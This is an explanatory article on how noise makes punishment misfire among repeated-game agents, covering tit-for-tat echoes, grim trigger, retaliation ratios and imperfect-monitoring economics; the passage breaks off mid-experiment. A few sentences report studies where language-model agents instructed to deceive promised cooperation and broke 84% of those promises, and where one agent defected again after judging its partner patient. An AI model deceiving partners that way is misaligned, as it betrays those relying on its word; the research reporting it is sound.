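# Misfiring punishment and retaliation spirals among learning agents under noise

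## What is a misfiring sanction, and where does the noise come from?

Agents that interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing whoever breaks it. A misfiring sanction is a punishment that falls on an agent that broke cooperation by accident or not at all. Suppose two software agents share a network link, and each runs its large transfers at night so that the other has a fast link by day. One afternoon, a scheduling fault starts the first agent's transfer early. The second agent finds the link congested and retaliates by running its own transfer at noon the next day. The first agent has no record of having broken the arrangement, so it treats the noon transfer as an unprovoked breach. It follows the same punishment rule as the second agent, so it will retaliate in turn, even though both agents still prefer the original arrangement.

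A sanction, or punishment, is an action that lowers another agent's payoff in response to a perceived defection. In the example, the second agent did exactly what its rule required given what it could see, but what it registered differed from what the other agent had chosen. Researchers call the source of such differences noise.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the reference game

Most work on this problem uses the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game whose discovery historians usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. A lone defector gets the temptation payoff T, two cooperators get the reward R each, two defectors get the punishment payoff P each, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's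 *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out, the game is a dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s, and many later studies have kept them:

| Payoff to an agent that… | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both agents defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since it averages 2.5 each per round.

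The reference game has these payoffs and a 1% chance that any move accidentally flips to its opposite. The agents make two moves a round between them, so at least one flips in about every fiftieth round, and the chance of getting through a hundred rounds without a flip is only about 13%.

Repetition makes cooperation possible when there is always some chance, δ, of another round. A defection today can then leave an agent worse off tomorrow, provided its partner reacts to it. If both agents know which round is the last, they will defect in it because they have no future to protect. Knowing this, they will also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

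The harshest reaction is grim trigger, which cooperates until the first observed defection and then defects forever. Without accidental flips, an agent that always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. The mathematician John Nash had already described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, and had noted that two players using it are in equilibrium, so neither gains by changing strategy alone.

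Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Because its punishment is short, it deters defection only if agents give more weight to future payoffs. An agent can defect once for 5, earn 0 in the next round while its partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Steady cooperation earns 3 + 3δ over the same two rounds, so defecting once earns more unless δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first.

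If the partner does not react to defection and always cooperates, defecting earns 5 every round, and no value of δ makes cooperation the better choice for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

Without errors, two agents playing grim trigger, or two playing tit-for-tat, never defect and so never have to carry out their threat to punish. With even a small error rate, they do punish each other. Under grim trigger the first error ends cooperation for good, while under tit-for-tat it can start a long exchange of defections. Axelrod's tournaments had no noise, so this damage did not appear in them. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared several forgiving strategies that reduce it.

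### Slips and misreadings

Action noise is an error in execution, where an agent chooses to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. Observation noise is an error in perception, where an agent cooperates but its partner registers a defection, or the reverse. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner’s dilemma game*, illustrates the difference with two Cold War incidents. In 1968 an American B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, which Ioannou treats as an error of execution. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, and Moscow later claimed it had been on a spy mission. Ioannou treats the shootdown as a misreading of the other side's action.

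A slip harms the partner, who gets 0 instead of 3 in the reference game, while the agent that slipped gets 5. After a misreading, both agents still have their 3, but one has a false belief about what the other did. That belief can be enough to start a quarrel. *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* (ASU News, 2021), which describes work by the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, counts people who feel wronged when nobody has wronged them as part of the danger.

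An agent that sees its own payoff exactly can therefore use it to check whether it has misread its partner's move. If it cooperated and received 3, its partner cannot have defected. The check fails when payoffs are noisy or arrive too late to use.

Ioannou adds another kind of error, in which an agent misreads its own last move. This can affect some strategies but not tit-for-tat, which looks only at the partner's move. No misreading affects an agent that always cooperates. Only agents that respond to what they observe can misfire, and these include every agent whose threat of punishment could keep a partner cooperating.

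How much harm an error does depends a good deal on who knows about it. If only the agent that erred knows, it can make amends or explain. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) retell a British officer's story from the trenches, where infantry on both sides were standing in the open when a German salvo arrived. A German soldier climbed onto the parapet to apologise and shouted, "It is not our fault. It is that damned Prussian artillery." Au and Nau think the British believed him because his explanation fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

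Often neither agent knows that noise has changed a move. In the 2005 tournament for which Au and Nau built their program, each move had a 10% chance of flipping, and neither player could tell whether its own move or the other's had flipped. Suppose one player chose to cooperate, the other chose to defect, and the first player's move flipped to defection. The first would think its partner had exploited it, while the second would record a mutual defection. The problem is worse in a cooperating pair, because the agent whose move flipped mistakes the punishment that follows for the first defection of the game.

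Experimenters can also show each player what the other intended. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013) had human participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which one move in eight was flipped. Some participants saw only their partner's actual move, while others also saw the intended one. Showing intentions raised cooperation to the level of games without errors, which suggests that most of the lost cooperation came from not knowing what the partner intended rather than from the errors themselves. Some punishment still misfired, though. When cooperation brought low returns, about 15% of participants punished a partner's defection even though they could see it was accidental.

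With a misreading the positions change. The agent that misread may find out alone, from its payoff or from a log. Whether its partner can find out depends on who sees the signals. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, separate the possibilities cleanly. In their experiment each move produced a signal that was correct 90% of the time. Under public observation both players saw both signals. Under private observation each player saw only the signal about the other's move. (In a control treatment, players simply saw each other's true moves.)

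Under public observation, a cooperator can see that its move produced a false signal, so it can tell why it is being punished. Under private observation it can't see this, so a partner that punishes a misread move appears to have defected without provocation. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of these games to this lack of common information. Mathew and Boyd propose that partners who disagree about what happened ask a third party for a public opinion, which would give them some common information.

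People cope with private observation better than the theory suggests. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, participants cooperated about as often under private observation as under the other arrangements, but they used more complicated strategies and were slower to start punishing than players who saw true moves.

### Where artificial agents get their noise

Theorists mostly model noise by flipping every move with the same small probability, independently of everything else. But artificial agents' errors have causes, which often persist from one round to the next.

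The simplest source of noise is an action that fails or arrives late, as when a request times out or a process crashes before delivering its half of an exchange. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, studied delay with language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, reads a description of the situation and chooses the next action. Two agents played a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could change their moves every second, but each change took effect only after a fixed delay. Over ten trials per setting, mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. In one trial, an agent that had defected and not yet faced retaliation concluded that its partner was patient, and chose to defect again. Delay can also mislead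 in the other direction, because an agent whose return to cooperation has not yet taken effect still appears to be defecting.

Agents also see only part of their surroundings, so they may mistake a side effect of another agent's work for a deliberate act. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had conflicting assignments on the same software, without being told about each other. They quickly assumed that the interference they met was deliberate.

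Noise can also come from the agent's own model of its partner. Many agents learn how the partner behaves and judge new moves against that model, which can be wrong even before any move has flipped. Au and Nau's program predicts the partner from a small set of rules. They show its limits with rules that look only at the last round and a partner that plays tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Rules with a one-round memory cannot express that strategy. In this eight-round example, the learned model gives the partner a 66% chance of cooperating after a single defection, although the real partner does not act randomly.

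If agents can exchange messages, one whose move was flipped by accident can say so, but its partner must still judge whether the message is true. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested messaging between language-model agents whose moves flipped 10% of the time. Agents instructed to be honest used messages to repair trust. Agents instructed to deceive used them to promise cooperation and then broke 84% of those promises, compared with about 1% or none for the honest agents.

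### Written rules and trained habits

Sanctions come from two sources. An engineered sanction is a rule that a designer wrote, such as tit-for-tat programmed into an agent or a penalty built into a platform. Nishimoto and colleagues describe a road intersection shared by robots and autonomous vehicles, where the system bars agents with a low reputation score from entering and suspends any agent that breaks the speed limit. A faulty speed reading would be enough to make the suspension rule misfire.

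A learned sanction is a habit that an agent acquires in training. The training is often reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. If retaliating increased its reward during training, the agent will tend to retaliate afterwards, even though nobody programmed it to. Language-model agents also acquire habits from their training. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave agents no aim except their own payoff and no way to send messages, the agents' choices most resembled harsh variants of tit-for-tat, including one that defects twice in response to each defection. After a mutual defection, the agents returned to cooperation only 9% of the time.

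One system can easily contain both kinds, as when a platform's written rule punishes an agent whose response to punishment is a trained habit. A designer can check a written rule for misfires by reading it and listing the observations that trigger the penalty and how long the penalty lasts. Trained strategies are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes players for the repeated prisoner's dilemma whose parameters a learning algorithm set over many games. They perform well against a wide range of opponents, but it is hard to calculate how one of them would act at a given moment. Usually the only way to learn what such a player does after an accident is to cause one and watch.

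## How does one accident turn into a long feud?

An accident becomes a feud when the punished agent treats the punishment as a new offence and retaliates. In the simplest example, two agents, A and B, play tit-for-tat in the reference game and cooperate until A's move flips in round 10.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
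| 10 | defect (slip) | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 11 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 13 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 11, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. The two are now out of step, and tit-for-tat has no way to bring them back. Strictly, only B's move in round 11 is a misfire, because it punishes a defection that A did not intend. From round 12 on, each agent punishes a defection that the other chose, so neither detects an error in its own play. Each averages 2.5 points a round, half a point less than under cooperation.

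The alternation lasts until another move flips. In a round where A is about to defect and B is about to cooperate, a flip of A's move makes both cooperate, and they continue to do so. A flip of B's move makes both defect, and they continue to do that instead. The two flips are equally likely, so the second accident is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. At 1% noise, it happens after about 50 rounds on average.

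Mutual defection is harder to leave than the alternation. A single flip only returns the pair to alternating defections, and they then need another flip of the right kind to get back to cooperation. Both moves could flip in the same round, but the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, report the same difficulty in their work on a noisy tournament program and conclude that tolerating a few defections for a while does less harm than falling into mutual defection.

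### Why less noise does not help in the long run

Play between such a pair is a Markov chain, which means the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current round. El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, describe a strategy by its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. With 1% noise, a tit-for-tat agent cooperates with probability 0.99 after its partner cooperates and 0.01 after its partner defects. Multiplying the two agents' probabilities gives the table below, where C is cooperation, D is defection and A's move comes first.

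| Outcome now | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| CD | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| DC | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| DD | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

Every row must add up to 100%, and here every column does too. So if each of the four outcomes has a probability of one quarter in one round, the same is true in the next. Because the pair can get from any outcome to any other, this is the only distribution that stays the same from round to round, and the probabilities approach it from any starting point.

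None of this depends on the noise being 1%. If ε is the chance that a move flips, each column adds up to (1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε², which is always 1. So for any ε between 0 and 1, exclusive, two tit-for-tat agents spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes. Their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, against 3 for unbroken cooperation. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) give the general formula, (R + S + T + P)/4, in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*. Two players who choose every move by tossing a coin earn the same average, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes.

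A noise level of one in a million does as much damage as one in a hundred, because tit-for-tat depends on accidents to end its feuds as well as to start them. At 1% noise, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds at a time, and the pair then takes about 150 rounds to return to it, with roughly 100 spent in alternating defection and 50 in mutual defection. At 0.01% noise, cooperation lasts about 5,000 rounds and the return takes about 15,000, so the proportions stay the same.

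Each agent loses half a point a round during alternation and two points a round during mutual defection. By these figures, each loses about 50 + 100 = 150 points in a breakdown at 1% noise before cooperation returns. Almost none of this loss comes from the flipped moves themselves, since two agents that always try to cooperate earn 2.99 points a round under the same noise.

However, two tit-for-tat agents can take many rounds to reach their low long-run average. Over the first 100 rounds, they average about 2.62 at 1% noise and 2.99 at 0.01%. The long-run average hardly matters if a relationship is likely to end before its first accident, but it may matter quite soon for software agents that exchange thousands of messages a day.

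### Grim trigger never recovers

A single accident ends cooperation between two grim-trigger agents, and no later flip can restore it. Suppose again that A's move flips in round 10. B sees the defection and defects from round 11 onwards. A has not yet seen B defect, so it cooperates in round 11, gets 0, and then defects from round 12 onwards.

The pair can still cooperate by accident, because each agent's intended defection comes out as cooperation 1% of the time. This raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.03. A pair has about a 2% chance of still cooperating after 200 rounds. Lower noise delays the collapse but doesn't change the outcome.

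Scores from games of limited length show the same order. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports total payoffs for a game with errors in which agents take turns moving. Two unconditional cooperators scored 190.0, two tit-for-tat agents 104.5 and two grim-trigger agents 28.1. Two agents that always defected scored 10.0, so the grim-trigger pair achieved very little of the possible gain from cooperation.

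Deliberate probing can set off grim trigger just as an accident can. Grim trigger placed 7th of 14 entries and then 52nd of 62 in Axelrod's noiseless tournaments. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, explains that some rules defected occasionally to test whether the other player would punish them. Grim trigger had no way to announce its threat beforehand and responded with permanent defection, so both sides scored badly for the rest of the game.

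### Misreadings start the same feud

A feud can also start when every move comes out as intended but each agent has a 1% chance of misreading its partner's last move. Suppose both agents cooperate in round 10, but B misreads A's move as a defection. B defects in round 11, A retaliates in round 12, and they keep taking turns defecting. The only difference from a feud started by a slip is that the first real defection is B's punishment.

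A second misreading ends the alternation in the same two ways as a second slip. An agent that mistakes a defection for cooperation cooperates next, which restores mutual cooperation, while an agent that mistakes cooperation for a defection defects next, which produces mutual defection. El Seidy and colleagues note that misreading alters tit-for-tat's four probabilities exactly as faulty execution does, so the table of transitions and the average of 2.25 stay the same.

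The kind of noise makes some difference for other strategies. Two grim-trigger agents that only misread each other end up earning exactly 1 per round, because neither ever cooperates by mistake once both are defecting. With the same noise, two unconditional cooperators earn the full 3.

### How researchers found the weakness

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread any given move. Defection rose, and tit-for-tat suffered from what he called "a long echo of alternating retaliations". It still came first, because many of the other rules were less forgiving and recovered less often once retaliation began.

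A year later, Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels", and proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy. This is consistent with Axelrod's rerun, which ranked tit-for-tat against a particular field of rules, because a rule can do badly and still win if its rivals do worse. Axelrod's games were also short. Over 200 rounds at 1% noise, two tit-for-tat agents average about 2.46, which is a substantial loss but still above their long-run level.

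Jonathan Bendor took up the problem of noise in 1987. The following year, Axelrod and Dion (1988), in *The further evolution of cooperation*, listed noise among the factors whose role theorists had come to understand better. The rankings reversed when Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a deliberately noisy computer tournament. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the rules that did well generally cooperated more than their partners. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, also found that noise reduced cooperation among people when a participant's partner played strict tit-for-tat.

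### The retaliation ratio

Most trained agents follow neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger exactly. The retaliation ratio, m, helps to compare these agents. It is the average number of further punishments that one defection or punishment directly provokes.

Start with one accidental defection. It provokes m punishments on average, each of those provokes m more, and so on, for an expected total of 1 + m + m² + m³ + …. Call this total N. Everything after the accident consists of m smaller feuds, each just like the original, so N = 1 + mN. Solving for N gives

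N = 1/(1 − m), provided that m is below 1.

If agents answer half of all defections with one punishment each, m is 0.5 and an accident leads to an average of two defections in total, counting the accident itself. At m = 0.9 the average total is 10. When m is below 1, each round of replies is smaller on average than the one before, so the feud ends without intervention. At m = 1 every defection leads to exactly one more on average, so the terms of the sum stop shrinking and the average total is infinite.

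Tit-for-tat as written is exactly on the line, at m = 1. In the reference game, 1% of intended punishments come out as cooperation, which lowers m to 0.99 and gives an average of 100 defections per accident. At a noise rate of ε, the average is 1/ε. Halving the noise halves the number of accidents but doubles the average length of each feud, so the average payoff does not improve.

When two agents have different habits, whether a feud dies out depends on the product of their ratios. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent meets a partner that answers only half of all defections, with no further flips. The product is 0.5, and the feud dies out quickly. A slip by the tit-for-tat agent leads to three defections on average, counting the slip itself, and a slip by its partner leads to four. One lenient agent is therefore enough to end a feud, though leniency can leave it worse off if its partner is looking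 for chances to exploit it.

When m is above 1, each defection provokes more than one reply. In the messaging experiments by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, some language-model agents resembled the harsh variant of tit-for-tat, which defects twice for each defection and so has an m of 2. If two agents using this variant play the reference game and A defects by mistake in round 10, B defects in rounds 11 and 12. A answers the first of these defections in rounds 12 and 13, when B already has new defections to answer. Both agents then defect in every round from round 12 onwards, until noise interferes. Each agent has only one move a round, so the punishments cannot keep multiplying, and the extra ones produce unbroken mutual defection instead. Under grim trigger, where one defection provokes endless punishment, m is infinite and the outcome is the same.

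### When punishments vary in severity

In the prisoner's dilemma an agent can only cooperate or defect, but most real sanctions vary in size. An agent can slow a partner's traffic by a little or a lot, or suspend it for an hour or a month. The severity of retaliation therefore matters as well as its frequency.

Suppose that each of the two agents sharing a network link answers every offence with g times the harm it perceives, and that a scheduling fault delays one of them by 10 minutes. With g = 0.8, the replies cause delays of 8 minutes, then 6.4, then about 5, and all the delays, including the original fault, total 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 minutes. With g = 1, the agents trade 10-minute delays forever. With g = 1.2, the tenth reply causes a delay of about 62 minutes, and the delays keep growing.

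If agents answer only some offences, one unit of harm provokes mg units in reply on average, which is the strength of each reply multiplied by the share of offences answered. Punishing every offence at half strength therefore calms a feud as much as punishing half of all offences at full strength.

Agents that try to reply in exact proportion may still escalate if they feel the harm they receive more strongly than the harm they do. *Two Eyes for an Eye*, a 2003 experiment by Shergill, Bays and colleagues, measured this effect. Pairs of participants took turns pressing on each other's finger through a force sensor. The experimenters told each participant to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither participant knew the other's instructions. The force began with a gentle push by a machine and rose by an average of 38% a turn over eight turns.

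A second test pointed to the cause. When 12 other participants tried to match a machine's push by pressing on their own finger, they pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the machine's force. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain discounts the force a person generates, so people who sincerely try to retaliate equally use too much force.

Only six pairs took part in the escalation test, and pressing a finger is very different from quarreling over resources. But Krakovsky's *More Tit Than Tat* reports a similar pattern in experiments with money by the psychologist Boaz Keysar. Participants took turns deciding how to split a sum. Those who had received what looked like a greedy split were less generous on their own turn, and the splits became more selfish with each change of roles.

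A program that records harm done and harm suffered in the same units has no such perceptual bias, but its data can still be biased. An agent on the shared link can time its own delayed transfers to the second, but it may have to guess how long it has delayed the other agent's.

Axelrod advised making the response "slightly less than the provocation" to keep an echo under control. If perception inflates each reply by 38%, that reduction is too small, because each side would have to aim for less than 72% of what it felt. He also cites a proposal by Richard Betts that NATO should move one American division for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised, which leaves far more room for error. The exchange could then grow only if the Soviet side answered each American division with more than three of its own.

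### Echo, mutual defection and escalation

Retaliation spirals can therefore take different courses, which need different repairs. In an echo, the agents take turns defecting, and the level of harm stays constant. Axelrod uses the term for blood feuds between clans, which can continue undiminished for generations as each side answers the other's last attack. An echo between two tit-for-tat agents ends as soon as the agent whose turn it is to punish cooperates instead.

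In a slide into mutual defection, both agents punish at once. Each loses two points a round in the reference game, compared with half a point in an echo, and one conciliatory move is no longer enough to restore cooperation. If only A cooperates, B still defects in that round. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so B cooperates while A defects, and the pair is back in an echo. To escape, both agents have to cooperate in the same round, or one has to keep cooperating until the other does too.

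In true escalation, each reply does more harm than the one before. This cannot happen in the reference game, where a single defection always takes the same amount from a cooperating partner. Where it can happen, every further exchange makes the punishments more severe, so the longer the agents delay, the more they must reduce them to end the feud. A ceiling on the size of any one sanction stops this growth but doesn't end the feud, because two agents with g above 1 will reach the ceiling and keep punishing each other at that level.

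## Why not simply stop punishing?

Two agents that never punished could not feud, but each could exploit the other freely. If agents could recognise accidents, they could excuse those and punish only deliberate defections. Under noise the two can look the same, so an agent that excuses everything that might be an accident lets its partner defect without being punished. Economists study this problem as imperfect monitoring. In their models, self-interested agents that rely on the threat of punishment must sometimes carry it out even when nobody has deliberately defected.

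### Price wars without cheats

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. If all the firms hold back production, the price stays high and they all profit, but any one of them could earn more by producing extra. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand happens to be weak. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all raise output to the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then cut back again.

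If the price wars are long enough, no firm overproduces, because the added risk of a price war outweighs the extra profit. Every price war then follows a fall in demand, and the firms can work this out, but they still have to fight it. If they agreed to overlook low prices because nobody had cheated, a firm could overproduce and blame weak demand, so they could no longer assume that nobody had cheated.

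A price war of this kind is a misfire, but it does not become a retaliation spiral. All the firms see the same price, so they start and stop the war together, and none of them treats the others' extra output as a new offence.

### What deterrence costs

In *Lectures 5—6*, Wolitzky (2024) calculates how much payoff such misfires lose in a prisoner's dilemma with a public signal, which both agents see. The same steps work with the reference game's payoffs if we leave out the accidental flips for now. After each round the signal is good or bad. It is bad with probability p if both agents cooperated, and with a higher probability q if one defected. The agents do not see each other's moves. The payoffs in the table are now averages, because otherwise an agent could work out its partner's move from its own score.

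Suppose that a bad signal costs each agent L points of future payoff, valued at the time of the signal's round. An agent that defects gains T − R at once and raises the chance of this loss by q − p. Defection does not pay as long as

(q − p)L ≥ T − R.

The smallest loss that deters is therefore L = (T − R)/(q − p). Two cooperators still get a bad signal with probability p in each round, so the punishment costs them pL a round on average. Subtracting this from R gives the average payoff, in which later rounds count for less according to δ:

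v = R − p(T − R)/(q − p).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, defecting gains 2 points and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.8, so each bad signal has to lead to a loss of 2.5 points to deter defection. Cooperators lose that amount in one round out of ten, which lowers their average from 3 to 2.75. If only half of all defections produce a bad signal (q = 0.5), the loss has to be 5 points and the average is 2.5.

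The agents can impose this loss on themselves by defecting together. For very patient agents, about 1.4 rounds of mutual defection per bad signal are enough in the first case and about 3.3 in the second. (They can average a fractional number of rounds by using a public coin toss to set the length of each punishment.) Although neither agent ever cheats, they spend an eighth of their rounds punishing in the first case and a quarter in the second.

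Less patient agents need longer punishments, and the longest possible one is permanent mutual defection. The loss it imposes, δ(v − P)/(1 − δ), must be at least L. This requires a δ of at least 0.59 when q is 0.9 and 0.77 when q is 0.5, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger without noise.

Beyond that point, more patience does not help. As Wolitzky explains, patient agents can switch to permanent defection less often after a bad signal, but each switch then lowers their payoff more, and the two effects cancel. The outcome depends on how well the signal separates cooperation from defection. In the reference game, the formula falls to the mutual-defection payoff of 1 when q is twice p. Joint punishment therefore cannot sustain cooperation, however patient the agents are, unless a bad signal is more than twice as likely after a defection as after cooperation.

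The formula gives the highest payoff available when both agents must always make the same move. They lose payoff because a single signal cannot show which of them defected, so both must be punished. Wolitzky shows that separate signals about each agent remove this loss if the agents can also pay each other. With error rates of 10%, an agent whose own signal is bad would pay its partner 2.5 points, and a refusal to pay would end cooperation. The fine still misfires in a tenth of rounds, but it goes to the other agent, so the payments cancel out over time and sufficiently patient agents keep the full average of 3.

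### Harsher punishment on stronger evidence

Most real evidence comes in degrees, so agents must also decide how bad a signal has to be before they punish. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that the best symmetric equilibria in Green and Porter's model use only two output levels. After some prices the firms continue with the best available arrangement, and after others they switch to the worst. If they used a milder punishment, they would have to apply it after a wider range of prices to deter equally well, and so would be punishing on weaker evidence.

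Punishing only strong evidence of defection can avoid much of the loss from mistaken punishment. Suppose that in the first example, where p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the bad signal comes in two grades. Two cooperators produce strong evidence of defection in 1% of rounds and weak evidence in 9%, while a defection produces strong evidence 50% of the time and weak evidence 40%. Agents that punish both grades alike earn 2.75, as before. If they punish only strong evidence, p falls to 0.01 and q to 0.5. Each punishment must then take away 4.1 points instead of 2.5, but the average payoff rises to 2.96. The agents must also be more patient, with a δ of at least 0.68.

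In 1990 Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti published a general method for finding which payoffs such threats can support. Agents need a motive to punish, so a threat's credibility depends on what would happen in every later round. With their method, which Wolitzky sets out, it is enough to check one round. The method tests a bounded set of payoffs. A payoff passes if agents can produce it by combining moves now with a promised future payoff from the same set after each signal, and neither agent gains by deviating now. If every payoff passes, the set is "self-generating", and agents can reach each payoff in it in equilibrium.

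The payoffs 1 and 2.75 pass this test when p is 0.1, q is 0.9 and the agents are patient enough. To get 1, both agents defect and expect 1 in future whatever the signal. To get 2.75, both cooperate and expect 2.75 after a good signal, or a lottery between 2.75 and 1 after a bad one. The largest self-generating set contains every payoff that agents can achieve with strategies based on public signals, so the method also shows which payoffs no such strategy can achieve.

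### When the punished agent cannot see the evidence

Under private observation, each agent gets its own signal about the other, so a punished agent doesn't know what prompted the punishment or when it is due to end.

The punisher may also have no reason to punish, as Wolitzky (2024) argues in *Lecture 8*. Suppose that the plan is for both agents to cooperate with certainty, and that their errors are independent. If B gets a bad signal about A but believes that A is following the plan, B must conclude that the signal is an error, however rare errors are. Because errors are independent, B also learns nothing from the signal about what A has seen. B therefore has no reason to change its behaviour, but if it ignores bad signals, A can defect without being punished.

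Green and Porter's firms also know that nobody has cheated. But a firm that sees a low price knows that its rivals have seen it too and are about to raise their output, so its best response is to join the price war. Private signals can also make punishing the best response if they are so closely correlated that an agent with a bad signal can be almost sure its partner has one too.

Endless punishment is especially damaging here. Compte (2002) studied strategies that never return to cooperation after defecting, in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*. If the players are patient enough, any equilibrium in such strategies gives them little more than the payoff each could guarantee alone, which is 1 in the reference game.

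One solution is to make an agent's beliefs about its partner's signals irrelevant. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines a belief-free equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other player has observed. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents can achieve this by keeping each other indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

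Wolitzky's version gives each agent a cooperating state and a defecting state. A cooperating agent that gets a bad signal switches to defecting with a fixed probability, and a defecting agent that gets a good signal switches back with another. With the reference payoffs, private signals that are wrong 10% of the time, and a δ of 0.9, these probabilities are about 17% and 8.5%. A defection then gains exactly as much now as it loses later, so the partner has nothing to gain from guessing what the agent saw. A pair that starts by cooperating has an expected average payoff of 2.75, the same as with the public signal, and the construction works for any δ of at least 0.61.

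That average gives most weight to the early rounds. If the same two agents kept these probabilities for thousands of rounds, they would spend nearly three quarters of them in mutual defection and average only about 1.5. When one agent is defecting and the other cooperating, the cooperator is about twice as likely to switch to defection as the defector is to switch to cooperation. With a δ of 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, so few pairs would play that long, but the rule would perform poorly in a long-running system.

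The idea was a breakthrough because it showed that players can cooperate even when their signals are private. Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, proved a partial folk theorem for almost perfect monitoring. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a folk theorem for accurate private signals, using simple randomising strategies. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, then proved one for independent signals without requiring them to be accurate. Ely and colleagues explain that this works by adding a review phase to the strategy, so that players judge each other on many signals. They also show that belief-free strategies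 are not enough for a folk theorem in most other games, even as the noise vanishes.

Real agents seem unlikely to play this way. The equilibrium depends on each agent punishing at exactly the right rate, but an agent that is indifferent between its moves loses nothing by ignoring its strategy. Wolitzky considers players who each have a slight, changing preference for one move or the other. That preference should decide the move, regardless of past signals. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how opponents behave can undermine them. This is a serious weakness for agents that learn, because their partners' behaviour keeps changing.

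If agents can publicly announce what they saw, much of the simpler theory of public signals applies again. People also seem more forgiving when they share the same evidence. In experiments, *Private Monitoring Revisited* found more lenient and forgiving strategies under public signals than under private ones, although public signals increased cooperation only when cooperating was costly and brought little benefit.

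### People who punish on noisy evidence

In the theory, agents choose the punishment that deters with the smallest loss, but human groups often don't. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how the severity of punishment affects groups that sometimes see false evidence. They put 339 students in Sydney in fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every participant either kept 20 points or contributed them all, which gave each member 10 points. Everyone earned 30 if all contributed and 20 if nobody did, but a participant always earned 10 more by keeping the points.

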